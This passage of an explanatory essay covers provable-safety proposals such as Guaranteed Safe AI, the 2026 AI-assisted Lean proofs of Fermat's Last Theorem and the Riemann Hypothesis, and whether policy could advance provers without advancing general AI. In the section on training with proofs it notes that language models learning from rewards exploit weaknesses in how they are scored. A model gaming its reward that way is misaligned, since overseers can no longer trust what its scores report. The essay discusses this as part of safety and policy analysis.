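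He thought the threats that worry people most were even harder to model. He argued that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely what a new virus will do. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also have to measure the body first, and in 2024 researchers at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

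Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't have to simulate every detail. His example was an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

In the ideal model E never changes, so the weight never moves farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point. The proof needs only an upper limit on E, not exact starting data. Dalrymple likewise requires a proof that covers every plausible starting condition. Complicated systems rarely have such a simple quantity, but engineers look for functions that play a similar role, called Lyapunov functions. Ammann wants to use trained neural networks where writing such a function by hand is hopeless, and a narrow AI system could do that work.

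Omohundro agreed that AI couldn't yet tell whether an arbitrary DNA sequence was harmful. He suggested that synthesisers make only sequences that a governing body has approved with a digital signature. The theorem would then be about signatures, and the governing body would judge whether a sequence was harmful. Another participant in the debate complained that Dickson had attacked a much stronger claim than the one in Guaranteed Safe AI, which mentions machines that can't make certain pathogens. The complaint is fair for the version with a list, but less fair for the ambitious version, which does claim to judge any sequence.

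Omohundro also argued that engineers already build reliable bridges from formal design rules, and that Lean could check whether an AI's design follows them. A critic answered that he could easily design a bridge that obeyed the rules and still collapsed. The rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Omohundro accepted that today's practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and wanted proofs that cover everything a specified class of attackers can do. Such a proof needs a model of the attackers as well as the bridge, and it must still match reality.

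Other participants pointed out that a guarantee can put a limit on the probability of failure without ruling it out. Dickson replied that even a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is unacceptable, and that any useful limit would take almost as much modelling as a near-certain guarantee. He is right about the pathogen, but his point about modelling doesn't hold for devices designed to be easy to analyse. A model of the warehouse cart, for example, needs only a cautious lower limit on its braking rate, not the detailed physics of tyres and floors.

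Dickson asked how anyone would know that the machine in front of them was the one in the proof and not a copy with a hidden flaw. Omohundro answered that hardware could erase its secret keys when someone tampers with it, so that an altered machine can no longer be identified as genuine. This helps against tampering after manufacture, but a buyer still has to trust the factory or inspect its work. Ammann lists the problem among those the programme has yet to solve.

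Last, Dickson expected AI to help with world models only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But people may be unable to read the AI's own model, and a safety proof must cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. The argument is also little reassurance that good models will come in time, because it infers their existence from the arrival of dangerous AI.

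### Experts and general models

Writing specifications takes broad understanding, but for many bounded systems people can supply it, so the AI doesn't need it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, specifications are routine in the design of automatic controllers, and engineers write them for collision avoidance in robots and for medical device software. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin's team published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that prevents aircraft from colliding. The team assumed that aircraft follow the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults.

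Much of an expert's work is finding out how a system operates in practice. ARIA reports that one ARIA team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building mathematical models of the processes. Ammann notes that such knowledge can be unspoken or divided among several parties. A stronger general model could generate better questions, but it would still need people's answers.

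The coding agents' success on CLEVER is the best evidence that general models can write specifications, but each CLEVER problem starts from a written description, which a supply chain or power grid doesn't have. Dalrymple and colleagues cite early work in which language models write models of the physical world as programs that people can read. They expect accurate prediction to be one of the main difficulties. Ammann aims to build tools for writing specifications jointly with AI but reports no results.

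Checking a draft specification may need less general ability than writing it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. For the login machine, the first version accepts the sequence of events at nine, ten and eleven o'clock, and the repaired one rejects it. Because both versions are formal, an SMT solver or a narrow prover could search for such a sequence, and a person could then read it and decide which version is right. This method cannot reveal a danger that both specifications leave out.

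Measurements can test the world model while the system runs. The cart could record how quickly it slows at every stop and switch to walking pace if the rate drops towards 0.4. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, with a trustworthy backup for systems that are unsafe to switch off.

They also propose training a prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the rest of the world and have less scope to seek power. Safety planners hope for this kind of narrow prover, but it couldn't determine whether 0.4 is a realistic braking rate on an oily floor, as a warehouse engineer could. Together, the prover and the engineer could produce a useful guarantee without a strong general model, though the engineer would have to start again for each new kind of machine. General models would save the most labour where a planner wants to cover thousands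 of different systems. If they stayed weak, the planner would have to choose fewer systems or hire more experts.

More expertise doesn't settle what counts as acceptable harm. ARIA funds six teams, from fields including economics, law and philosophy, to study how specifications can reflect society's values. People disagree about borderline cases, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. A stronger model could draft more definitions of harm, but people would still have to choose among them.

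## Forecasts of machine-formalised research mathematics, and what happened

Forecasts about formal mathematics are fairly easy to check because proving a theorem doesn't involve physical systems or patients. The main difficulty is that few forecasters gave a date, and fewer said what would count as success.

### Expectations before 2026

In 2020, Szegedy forecast a human-level mathematical reasoner by 2030, but he gave no test for whether a system qualifies. One reasonable test is whether an AI system supplies the main steps of a proof that leading mathematicians had long failed to find.

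Kevin Buzzard's forecast is more precise because it was a funding plan. The EPSRC, a British research council, gave him £1 million over five years to work on Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. He explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, add modern number theory to Mathlib, and write a guide to the modern proof.

That promise was sensible given the speed of human teams. The well-known mathematician Terence Tao led a group of volunteers that formalised the 33-page proof of Marton's conjecture in three weeks, or about a page and a half a day. Buzzard, quoted in MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, called this "spectacular". According to the Simons Foundation, people at a workshop worked eight hours a day for five days to finish formalising the prime number theorem.

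### The results of August to November 2026

AI systems had already produced isolated results. Lean's list of milestones includes a "vibe-coded" proof, meaning one that AI wrote from a person's prompts, which settled Erdős Problem 707 in October 2025. The larger results came within four months of each other:

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who or what found the mathematics | Lean code | Version for people to read |
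|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | At least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line | unreleased Claude | complete | paper and a short note for experts |
| 4 September | Fermat's Last Theorem | Wiles and Taylor, in the 1990s | over 13.4 million lines, by an unreleased Claude | the published proof |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes breakdown | OpenAI's agents | complete | a paper that differs from the code |
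| October | 722 manuscripts | an OpenAI model | for about 45% of them | the manuscripts |
| 20 November | Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge and an unreleased Claude | about 17 million lines | none |

The August result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann Hypothesis states that every zero other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2, so it lies on a vertical line in the complex plane called the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on that line.

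According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. In a second session, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens and raised the bound to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to prove the full hypothesis.

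The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was already known, so the result measures formalisation alone. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude's agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, with only occasional high-level guidance from people. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that an earlier run stalled because the agents lost track of the project's state. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator on it himself. He notes that the formalisation adds nothing to the mathematics, which he was already 99.9% sure was correct.

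On 30 September OpenAI announced that every zero of the zeta function has real part at most 7/8. Tao called this the most substantial advance on the Riemann Hypothesis in 50 years, according to MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's proof of the whole hypothesis followed seven weeks later.

### Six weeks on the Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge began serious work on 6 October and turned to the distribution of primes on 20 October. The main breakthrough came on 15 November and the more general theorem followed a day later, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a summary of Japanese reporting. He then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the result, because the company was about to list its shares.

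The proof bounds a sum over primes in which every power of a prime p has weight log p and every other number has weight 0. The weights of the numbers up to 10 add up to log 2,520, or about 7.8, and for large x the total is close to x. A zero of the Riemann zeta function with real part β larger than 1/2 would make the error in this approximation swing by roughly x^β. At x = 10¹², an error of order √x is about a million, while a zero with real part 0.6 would allow swings of about 16 million.

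A theorem of Edmund Landau implies that the error would have to swing in both directions, so bounding it from above is enough. Alpöge's argument bounds a smoothed version of the sum by about x^(1/2) on long intervals, from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. This excludes zeros to the right of the critical line, and a symmetry of the zeta function then excludes those to the left.

The mathematician Jon Keating compared the way Alpöge obtains the bound to an old trick of Chebyshev's, which uses divisibility to turn a bound on one whole number into a bound on primes. For example, the number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is 184,756. Every prime between 10 and 20 must divide that number, which equals 4 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19. The number is less than 4¹⁰, so the product of those primes must be less than 4¹⁰ too.

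Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about function fields, which behave much like the whole numbers but are easier to handle. Stepanov's method uses derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be (Hindustan Times). He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also wrote that his account of Claude's parts, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

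### How people checked the proof in a day

Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean files on 20 November. The Hindustan Times expected reviewers to need weeks to confirm that the theorem was the famous one and that the proof had no gaps or extra assumptions. The Lean and Mathlib communities published their certification the next day, with backing from the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative.

They could move so quickly because Mathlib already contained the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on the project that added it. It takes up a couple of lines:

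```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

For every complex number `s`, if the zeta function is zero at `s`, and `s` is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of `s` is 1/2. The statement avoids two errors that a careless translator could make. Because `s.re` is a real number, Lean treats `1 / 2` as a half instead of rounding it down to 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib has to assign one, but the condition `s ≠ 1` makes that value irrelevant.

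A reader must still trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. Loeffler and Stoll's project gives some reason for that trust by also using this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved this statement. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, to use one of them, comparator, the user writes a trusted file containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, and lists the permitted axioms. The tool then checks that the other party's file proves the same theorem using only those axioms. The user must trust everything the trusted file imports, and must not have compiled the other party's code beforehand, since that code could have tampered with the trusted file.

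Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the communities also ran several proof checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the Lean source could not affect the checkers. One of them, con-ron, has a formal proof of soundness, as does con-leche. Dozens of people rebuilt the code without errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

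Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the most detailed record. He compiled all 175,187 files and found that they relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, stopped on five files when it reached a limit on computing steps. It accepted them after he raised the limit.

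Sutherland also tested whether the theorem implies other statements that are equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful check because some of the equivalents are elementary. In one listed on MathWorld, the divisors of any whole number n add up to at most H + eᴴ · log H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3.

All this is much stronger evidence than most new proofs get within a day, and it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the result.

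### A proof that people can't yet read

In the note, Alpöge said that a written version of the argument was more than 250,000 pages long. According to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he called the figure a joke three days later and said the Lean code contained a lot of obvious junk but compiled. In the same article, Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, says he thinks the community could produce a readable proof of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

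The code shrank quickly. On 25 November a group led by L. Sernau released one rewrite of 76,149 lines and a more readable one of 299,902, not counting blank lines and comments. The shorter one is less than 1/200 the length of the original. Sutherland confirmed that both prove the same five theorems.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who had repeated the checks, published a working explanation for the zeta function by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from the bound on primes but takes the bound's hardest estimates from the Lean code, so a specialist can follow part of the argument and must rely on Lean for the rest.

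A 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, which appeared on the same day as Alpöge's note, claims a still more general result. It is written in ordinary mathematical prose that mathematicians could read, but volunteers found gaps in it and reported counterexamples, checked in Lean, to some of its intermediate statements. As of late November, mathematicians could not trust Masullo's proof. They could trust the proof reported in Alpöge's note, although it was unreadable.

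The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the hypothesis. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute calls the announcement a moment "of enormous historic significance" and expects the route to human understanding will be arduous. Its rules predate AI proofs, but it stands by their principles, which require correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

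Under those rules, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it, so an award before December 2028 is unlikely. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, and has since moved it to a list of active problems, according to HeadTopics. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

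### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Made | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy: a human-level mathematical reasoner within a decade | 2020 | Met about four years early, on the test suggested above |
| Buzzard: Fermat reduced to 1980s results in five years | in his funding plan | Claude formalised the whole proof in 11 days |
| Anthropic: the techniques behind the 67.2% bound won't prove the Riemann Hypothesis | August 2026 | Not contradicted, since Alpöge used different techniques |
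| Buzzard: formalisation of modern research "on the fly" | 4 September 2026, no deadline | Partly met |
| Hindustan Times: weeks to check Alpöge's files | 20 November 2026 | One day |
| Alpöge: the argument "massively simplified, likely immediately" | 20 November 2026 | Met for the Lean code within five days, but not for a written proof |
| Saha: a readable proof under 10,000 pages | November 2026 | Open |

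The forecasts about speed were too cautious, though Buzzard's plan was a promise about what people could do, not a prediction about AI. Szegedy was right about the date but not the method. Alpöge also chose the direction of the work, so a strict reader could still say the system wasn't a mathematician in its own right.

### What "routine" means now

Buzzard's forecast of formalisation "on the fly" has come true in a few prominent cases. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, held back a result in September because its Lean check hadn't finished (Computational Complexity). The Riemann Hypothesis has a formal proof, but no one has yet written a readable one. But fewer than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean code, although OpenAI has some of the strongest models and good reason to use them for formalisation.

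The cost per page is hard to estimate. Buzzard describes Claude's Fermat run as covering thousands of pages of literature. Even 2,000 pages in 11 days would be over 100 times faster than the work on Marton's conjecture, but he wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. LeanMarathon spent less than $1,000 in model fees on each of its two shorter papers.

The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to its cost because AI-written code can be much longer than necessary. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the written proof. A commenter on the Computational Complexity blog reports factors of around 1,000 for some AI-assisted proofs about Turing machines, where the bookkeeping is tedious. Another commenter attributes the length more to the AI than to the subject, and the rewritten Riemann code supports that view.

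Gaps in Mathlib are also less of an obstacle to finishing a proof than they were. The Fermat and Riemann projects both built what it lacked. The Fermat code alone is over five times the size of Mathlib and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile. But none of this code is added to Mathlib until people review it, and Buzzard is still adding basic objects from modern number theory by hand. Large private libraries may also stop working when Lean changes, as older code often has.

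A famous problem needs little human review, because experts vetted its statement long before anyone had a proof. A new theorem about newly defined objects has no vetted statement in Mathlib, so people have to review its definitions, as they did for matrix-product states. Planners who want verified software usually need the same kind of review.

### The order in which the abilities arrived

The delay between a proof and its formal version has fallen sharply. It was 31 years for Fermat's Last Theorem and weeks for Marton's conjecture, which people formalised. By August 2026 Claude and an Anthropic employee were formalising the new bound on zeta zeros while mathematicians were still studying it, and in November the only complete proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was the formal one.

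AlphaProof reached contest-level formal ability early, in 2024, with a small network of its own, when general models were much weaker. But the research results of 2026 all relied on general models, most of them unreleased and among the strongest in existence. That same year, Mozilla was using Claude to find hundreds of security bugs in Firefox. Research-level formal ability therefore arrived together with strong general ability, and the planner gained no lead time.

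This order partly reflects where the money went. According to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, the BBC cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing to attack such problems, about as much as the AI for Math Fund has raised for all its projects together. A specialised prover with a comparable budget might have reached research mathematics earlier, or it might have stalled for lack of ideas and statements.

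Anthropic's experience with Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that some of the gain came from better organisation. Its agents failed when they lost track of the project and succeeded once they had a shared plan in Prove2Me. Researchers could test how much the model mattered by repeating the project on the same platform with a Claude model from 2024 or 2025. If the older model completed most of the project, even at a higher cost, better tools could have made research-scale formalisation possible before the models of 2026.

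## Whether policy could advance provers without advancing general AI

Provers and general models have improved together, so a planner has to imagine what would happen if only provers improved. Suppose governments had stopped general models from improving in mid-2024, when the best ones included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Suppose also that existing models stayed available, work on provers, Lean and Mathlib continued, and computing kept getting cheaper.

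### A freeze in mid-2024

Starting from an old base model would hold provers back less than one might expect. DeepSeek's two 7B provers share a 2024 base model, yet the later one scored over 20 points higher on miniF2F with far fewer attempts. But it learned from DeepSeek's 671B prover, whose own base model came out after mid-2024. Under the freeze, a planner would still have the training methods but not the 671B prover.

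Without better teachers, a prover would have to learn from its own verified work. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) tested self-play on verified Rust programs, using a program verifier to decide which solutions counted. The model improved with practice, though from a low base. After training on one set of problems, it solved 25.3% of a second set in one attempt, compared with 11.0% when trained with a simpler method of learning from its own successes. On a third set, the scores were 16.2% and 11.0%.

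At proof time, general models seem able to do more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean, and prover developers could still narrow that gap under a freeze. In *LEAP* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.2% on the easier set of olympiad problems when it wrote proofs in ordinary language, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% in Lean with 128 attempts per problem. Giving the newer model a correct written proof to translate didn't raise its Lean score. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), by contrast, three models succeeded in Lean on 20 of 63 tries when they wrote an informal proof first, compared with 10 when they didn't. Either way, better Lean skills would let a prover use ideas that general models can already produce. Models from mid-2024 could produce fewer such ideas, so the gap would close sooner if the freeze held general models at that level.

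*Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence of how much a small prover could add to a fixed general model. In the system it describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes lemmas, and DeepSeek's 7B prover tries each one up to 128 times. The proved lemmas then help with the main theorem. The system solved five International Mathematical Olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024. It solved considerably more when the researchers proved the hardest lemmas by hand or assumed them, so a stronger small prover would have raised the total with the same general model. However, DeepSeek's prover tended to ignore the finished lemmas, and a general model had to assemble the final proofs.

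Special training can improve a model that translates written mathematics into formal statements, even if its base model stays the same. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) used a translator built on a Qwen2.5 coding model to help assemble about 1.5 million statements. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, Khaitan, Ortega and Arora (2026) collected 4,076 examples from 832 research projects of how faithful Lean statements differ from their written sources. Training on Lean from such projects raised the share of statements that agreed with the project's own version from 30% to 39%, and the figure for complete proofs from 11% to 20%. People produce this kind of material as a by-product of formalising mathematics, and more than 9,000 GitHub repositories depend on Lean, according to Lean FRO.

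New definitions would be the hardest to obtain because people would have to write them. Few people know both graduate mathematics and Lean, according to *There is no systematic pipeline*, an opinion post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Under a mid-2024 freeze, provers could probably still pass AlphaProof's level on contest problems and verify small functions, but projects the size of the Fermat proof would need large human teams.

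### A freeze in 2020

If the freeze had come in 2020, the strongest general model would have been OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write fluent paragraphs but was of little use for translating mathematics into formal language or planning a proof. Even the much better models of 2022 mistranslated most competition problems.

In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a small prover from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. They then trained it further with an AlphaProof-style search for 45 hours on eight graphics processors. It proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. That score only roughly matches VIALEAN's without a language model, and Kripner and Straka say their prover isn't ready for olympiad or Putnam problems.

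NanoProof still practised on 96,967 statements that software had translated. At half an hour per statement, 24 experts could write that many in a year for about $2.4 million, assuming $100,000 each, so a planner without translation software could afford them. AlphaProof's network also began without a general model's weights, so a planner in 2020 could also have tried a much larger version of the same approach, though AlphaProof's gains shrank as its computing power grew.

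Moving the freeze from 2024 back to 2020 would therefore mostly raise the cost of proving contest mathematics. For software and research mathematics, it would also make provers less capable, because nobody could hire enough experts to write the definitions and invariants for thousands of programs, and the older model could do little of that work.

### Whether work on provers speeds up general AI

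The freeze assumes that better provers don't make general models better, but proofs are attractive training material for those models. A language model learning from rewards will exploit any weakness in how people score it, and a proof-checking kernel is hard to fool when the problem is stated correctly. The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* predicts that the large laboratories will train on Lean for this reason, but warns that Lean can fail. Kripner and Straka found that their interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, and had to correct the interface.

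*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean proofs to train general models on ordinary mathematics problems without an answer key. A model attempts each problem several times, and the most common answer goes to a Lean prover. If the prover verifies that answer, the attempts that gave it earn a reward. If it can't, the system penalises that answer and spreads a small reward among the others. On three models with up to 7 billion parameters, this reportedly matched training on known answers, with gains that carried over to coding and general tests. A better prover would verify more answers, so progress on provers would directly improve the training of general models.

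Proof tools can also label data. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, 2025) used Z3 and Isabelle to mark 40,000 reasoning steps as right or wrong, then trained small general models on the labels to find mistakes in ordinary-language reasoning. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, 2026) removed one condition from each of several thousand theorems and rewarded a 4B model for finding counterexamples. They checked the counterexamples with Python programs rather than a proof assistant, so their study bears on formal training only by analogy. Liang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between a 7B Kimina prover and the mathematics model it started from.

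| Study | Training | Test in ordinary language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Lean proofs | MATH, competition problems | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | Lean proofs | AIME 2024, harder contest | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| Kamoi and colleagues | steps labelled by Z3 and Isabelle | choosing the best of seven answers, mathematics | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Kamoi and colleagues | the same | telling right steps from wrong (50 is chance) | 75.9 | 85.8 |
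| Zouak and colleagues | counterexamples checked in Python | GSM8K, school word problems | 83% | 88% |

Training on Lean proofs made the Kimina model worse at ordinary mathematics. The comparison covers only one pair of models and the 30 problems of the AIME contest, but the result agrees with the narrowness that Yuan and colleagues found in the Goedel provers. Liang and colleagues attribute the problem to a reward that counts only finished proofs, which trains a model to rely on tactics such as `omega` instead of looking for structure.

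The positive results are smaller than they look. Kamoi's checkers became much better at spotting wrong steps, but they chose only slightly better answers overall and slightly worse ones on some benchmarks. In Zouak's experiment, the score on another set of mathematics problems rose from 13% to 65%, largely because the original model hadn't followed the answer format. Imitating worked counterexamples didn't raise the GSM8K score, so the five-point gain came from the reward stage. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) cites evidence that even meaningless rewards can raise mathematics scores, so a few points on an easy test are weak evidence about the effect of formal training in particular.

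Skill in mathematics doesn't reliably spread to programming either. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on informal mathematics helped with puzzles but often lowered coding scores. Using a formal language while solving a problem can still help. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 86% of a set of Python tasks directly, and would solve about 88% if it tried Dafny first and returned to plain Python when that failed. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) let a general model check its answers in Lean while solving contest problems, and reports perfect scores on three recent contests with no extra training.

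These experiments suggest that formal training has a small spillover effect, strongest in mathematics. But they used small models, and none measured hacking or autonomous research, the abilities that worry safety planners. A frontier company could get a larger effect by combining formal training with far more computing, and it might not publish the result.

Talent and money also move between the two fields. Miranda notes that Harmonic and Axiom are both built on Lean, and Harmonic's founders hope to reach beyond mathematics. Reinforcement-learning methods pass in both directions. The DeepSeek provers, for example, borrowed heavily from work on general reasoning. But if large companies train on Lean anyway, one more grant for a prover does little to advance general AI. A public collection of well-written statements may matter more, because every laboratory can train on it. This makes it hard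 for a planner to help provers alone, since good statements are also what an independent prover needs most.

### Could a law tell a prover from a general model?

A policy that limits general models but spares provers needs a legal test to tell them apart. The closest existing test is in the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* summarises the definition of a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into various other systems. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps, or FLOP) and it can generate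 text, audio, images or video. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may face further duties for posing systemic risk.

A test based only on the amount of computing would sort provers badly. Kripner and Straka's estimates imply about 10²¹ FLOP for NanoProof, about 10²⁴ for the base models behind several open provers, and more than 10²⁵ for AlphaProof. The AlphaProof network that writes Lean tactics is small, but the system's long practice runs would put it in the highest class if regulators counted them as training.

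The guidelines allow for such cases, because the threshold is only indicative. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only narrow tasks, and a model below it may be general-purpose if it is broadly capable. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the example of a model that exceeds the threshold and produces text but does only speech transcription well. By the same reasoning, AlphaProof would probably not count as general-purpose.

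The Kimina prover is harder to classify. Its developers started from a mathematics model in the general-purpose Qwen family and trained it to write Lean, so in normal use it looks like the transcription model. But Liang and colleagues found that, with suitable prompting, it still solved 78.7% of ordinary competition problems. It is debatable whether mathematics in two languages is "a wide range of distinct tasks". Goedel-Prover-V2 started from the more broadly trained Qwen3, and nobody has published how much of Qwen3's other ability it retains. A regulator would have to try hard to bring out each prover's other abilities, through prompting and probably some retraining, because a developer who wants an exemption has an incentive not to test thoroughly. The guidelines also address when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited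 GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, but they aren't binding.

A rule about how developers build a prover would be easier to enforce. It could exempt provers that are trained from scratch on mathematics and code and release only proofs the kernel accepts. NanoProof would qualify, and AlphaProof probably would. The DeepSeek, Goedel and Kimina provers would not, and neither would Claude in a Lean loop, so the exemption would leave out almost every system that now leads the benchmarks. The rule also couldn't stop a company from using an exempt prover to generate rewards for its general models.

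### What remains if the two can't be separated

Supporters of provers can accept all this and still defend the spending, because even if every strong prover comes with a strong general model, somebody has to decide what the model works on. Claude won't verify a hospital's software until someone writes the specification, pays for the proof and installs the result. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* follows this logic by directing money to tools and applications. The Institute for Progress's *The Infinity Project* argues on security grounds for AI that can do proof-based mathematics, because engineers now verify systems case by case and general results would apply to many at once.

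Verification tools are also useful regardless of who or what wrote the proofs. Lean FRO says Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects long before language models could program. Z3 was less suited to verifying whole programs because a small edit to the code could break a proof, one of the problems that led de Moura to start Lean.

This is a good argument for funding verification, but it is weaker than the one the planner began with, because the planner can no longer hope to have strong provers years before dangerous general models. Defenders can still start early on the slow human work of choosing critical systems, writing their specifications and training people to review them. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, no programme trains graduate students to formalise mathematics from scratch. A funder could start one now. Its graduates would write the statements that provers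 need if general models stalled, or check the statements that the models write if they kept improving.
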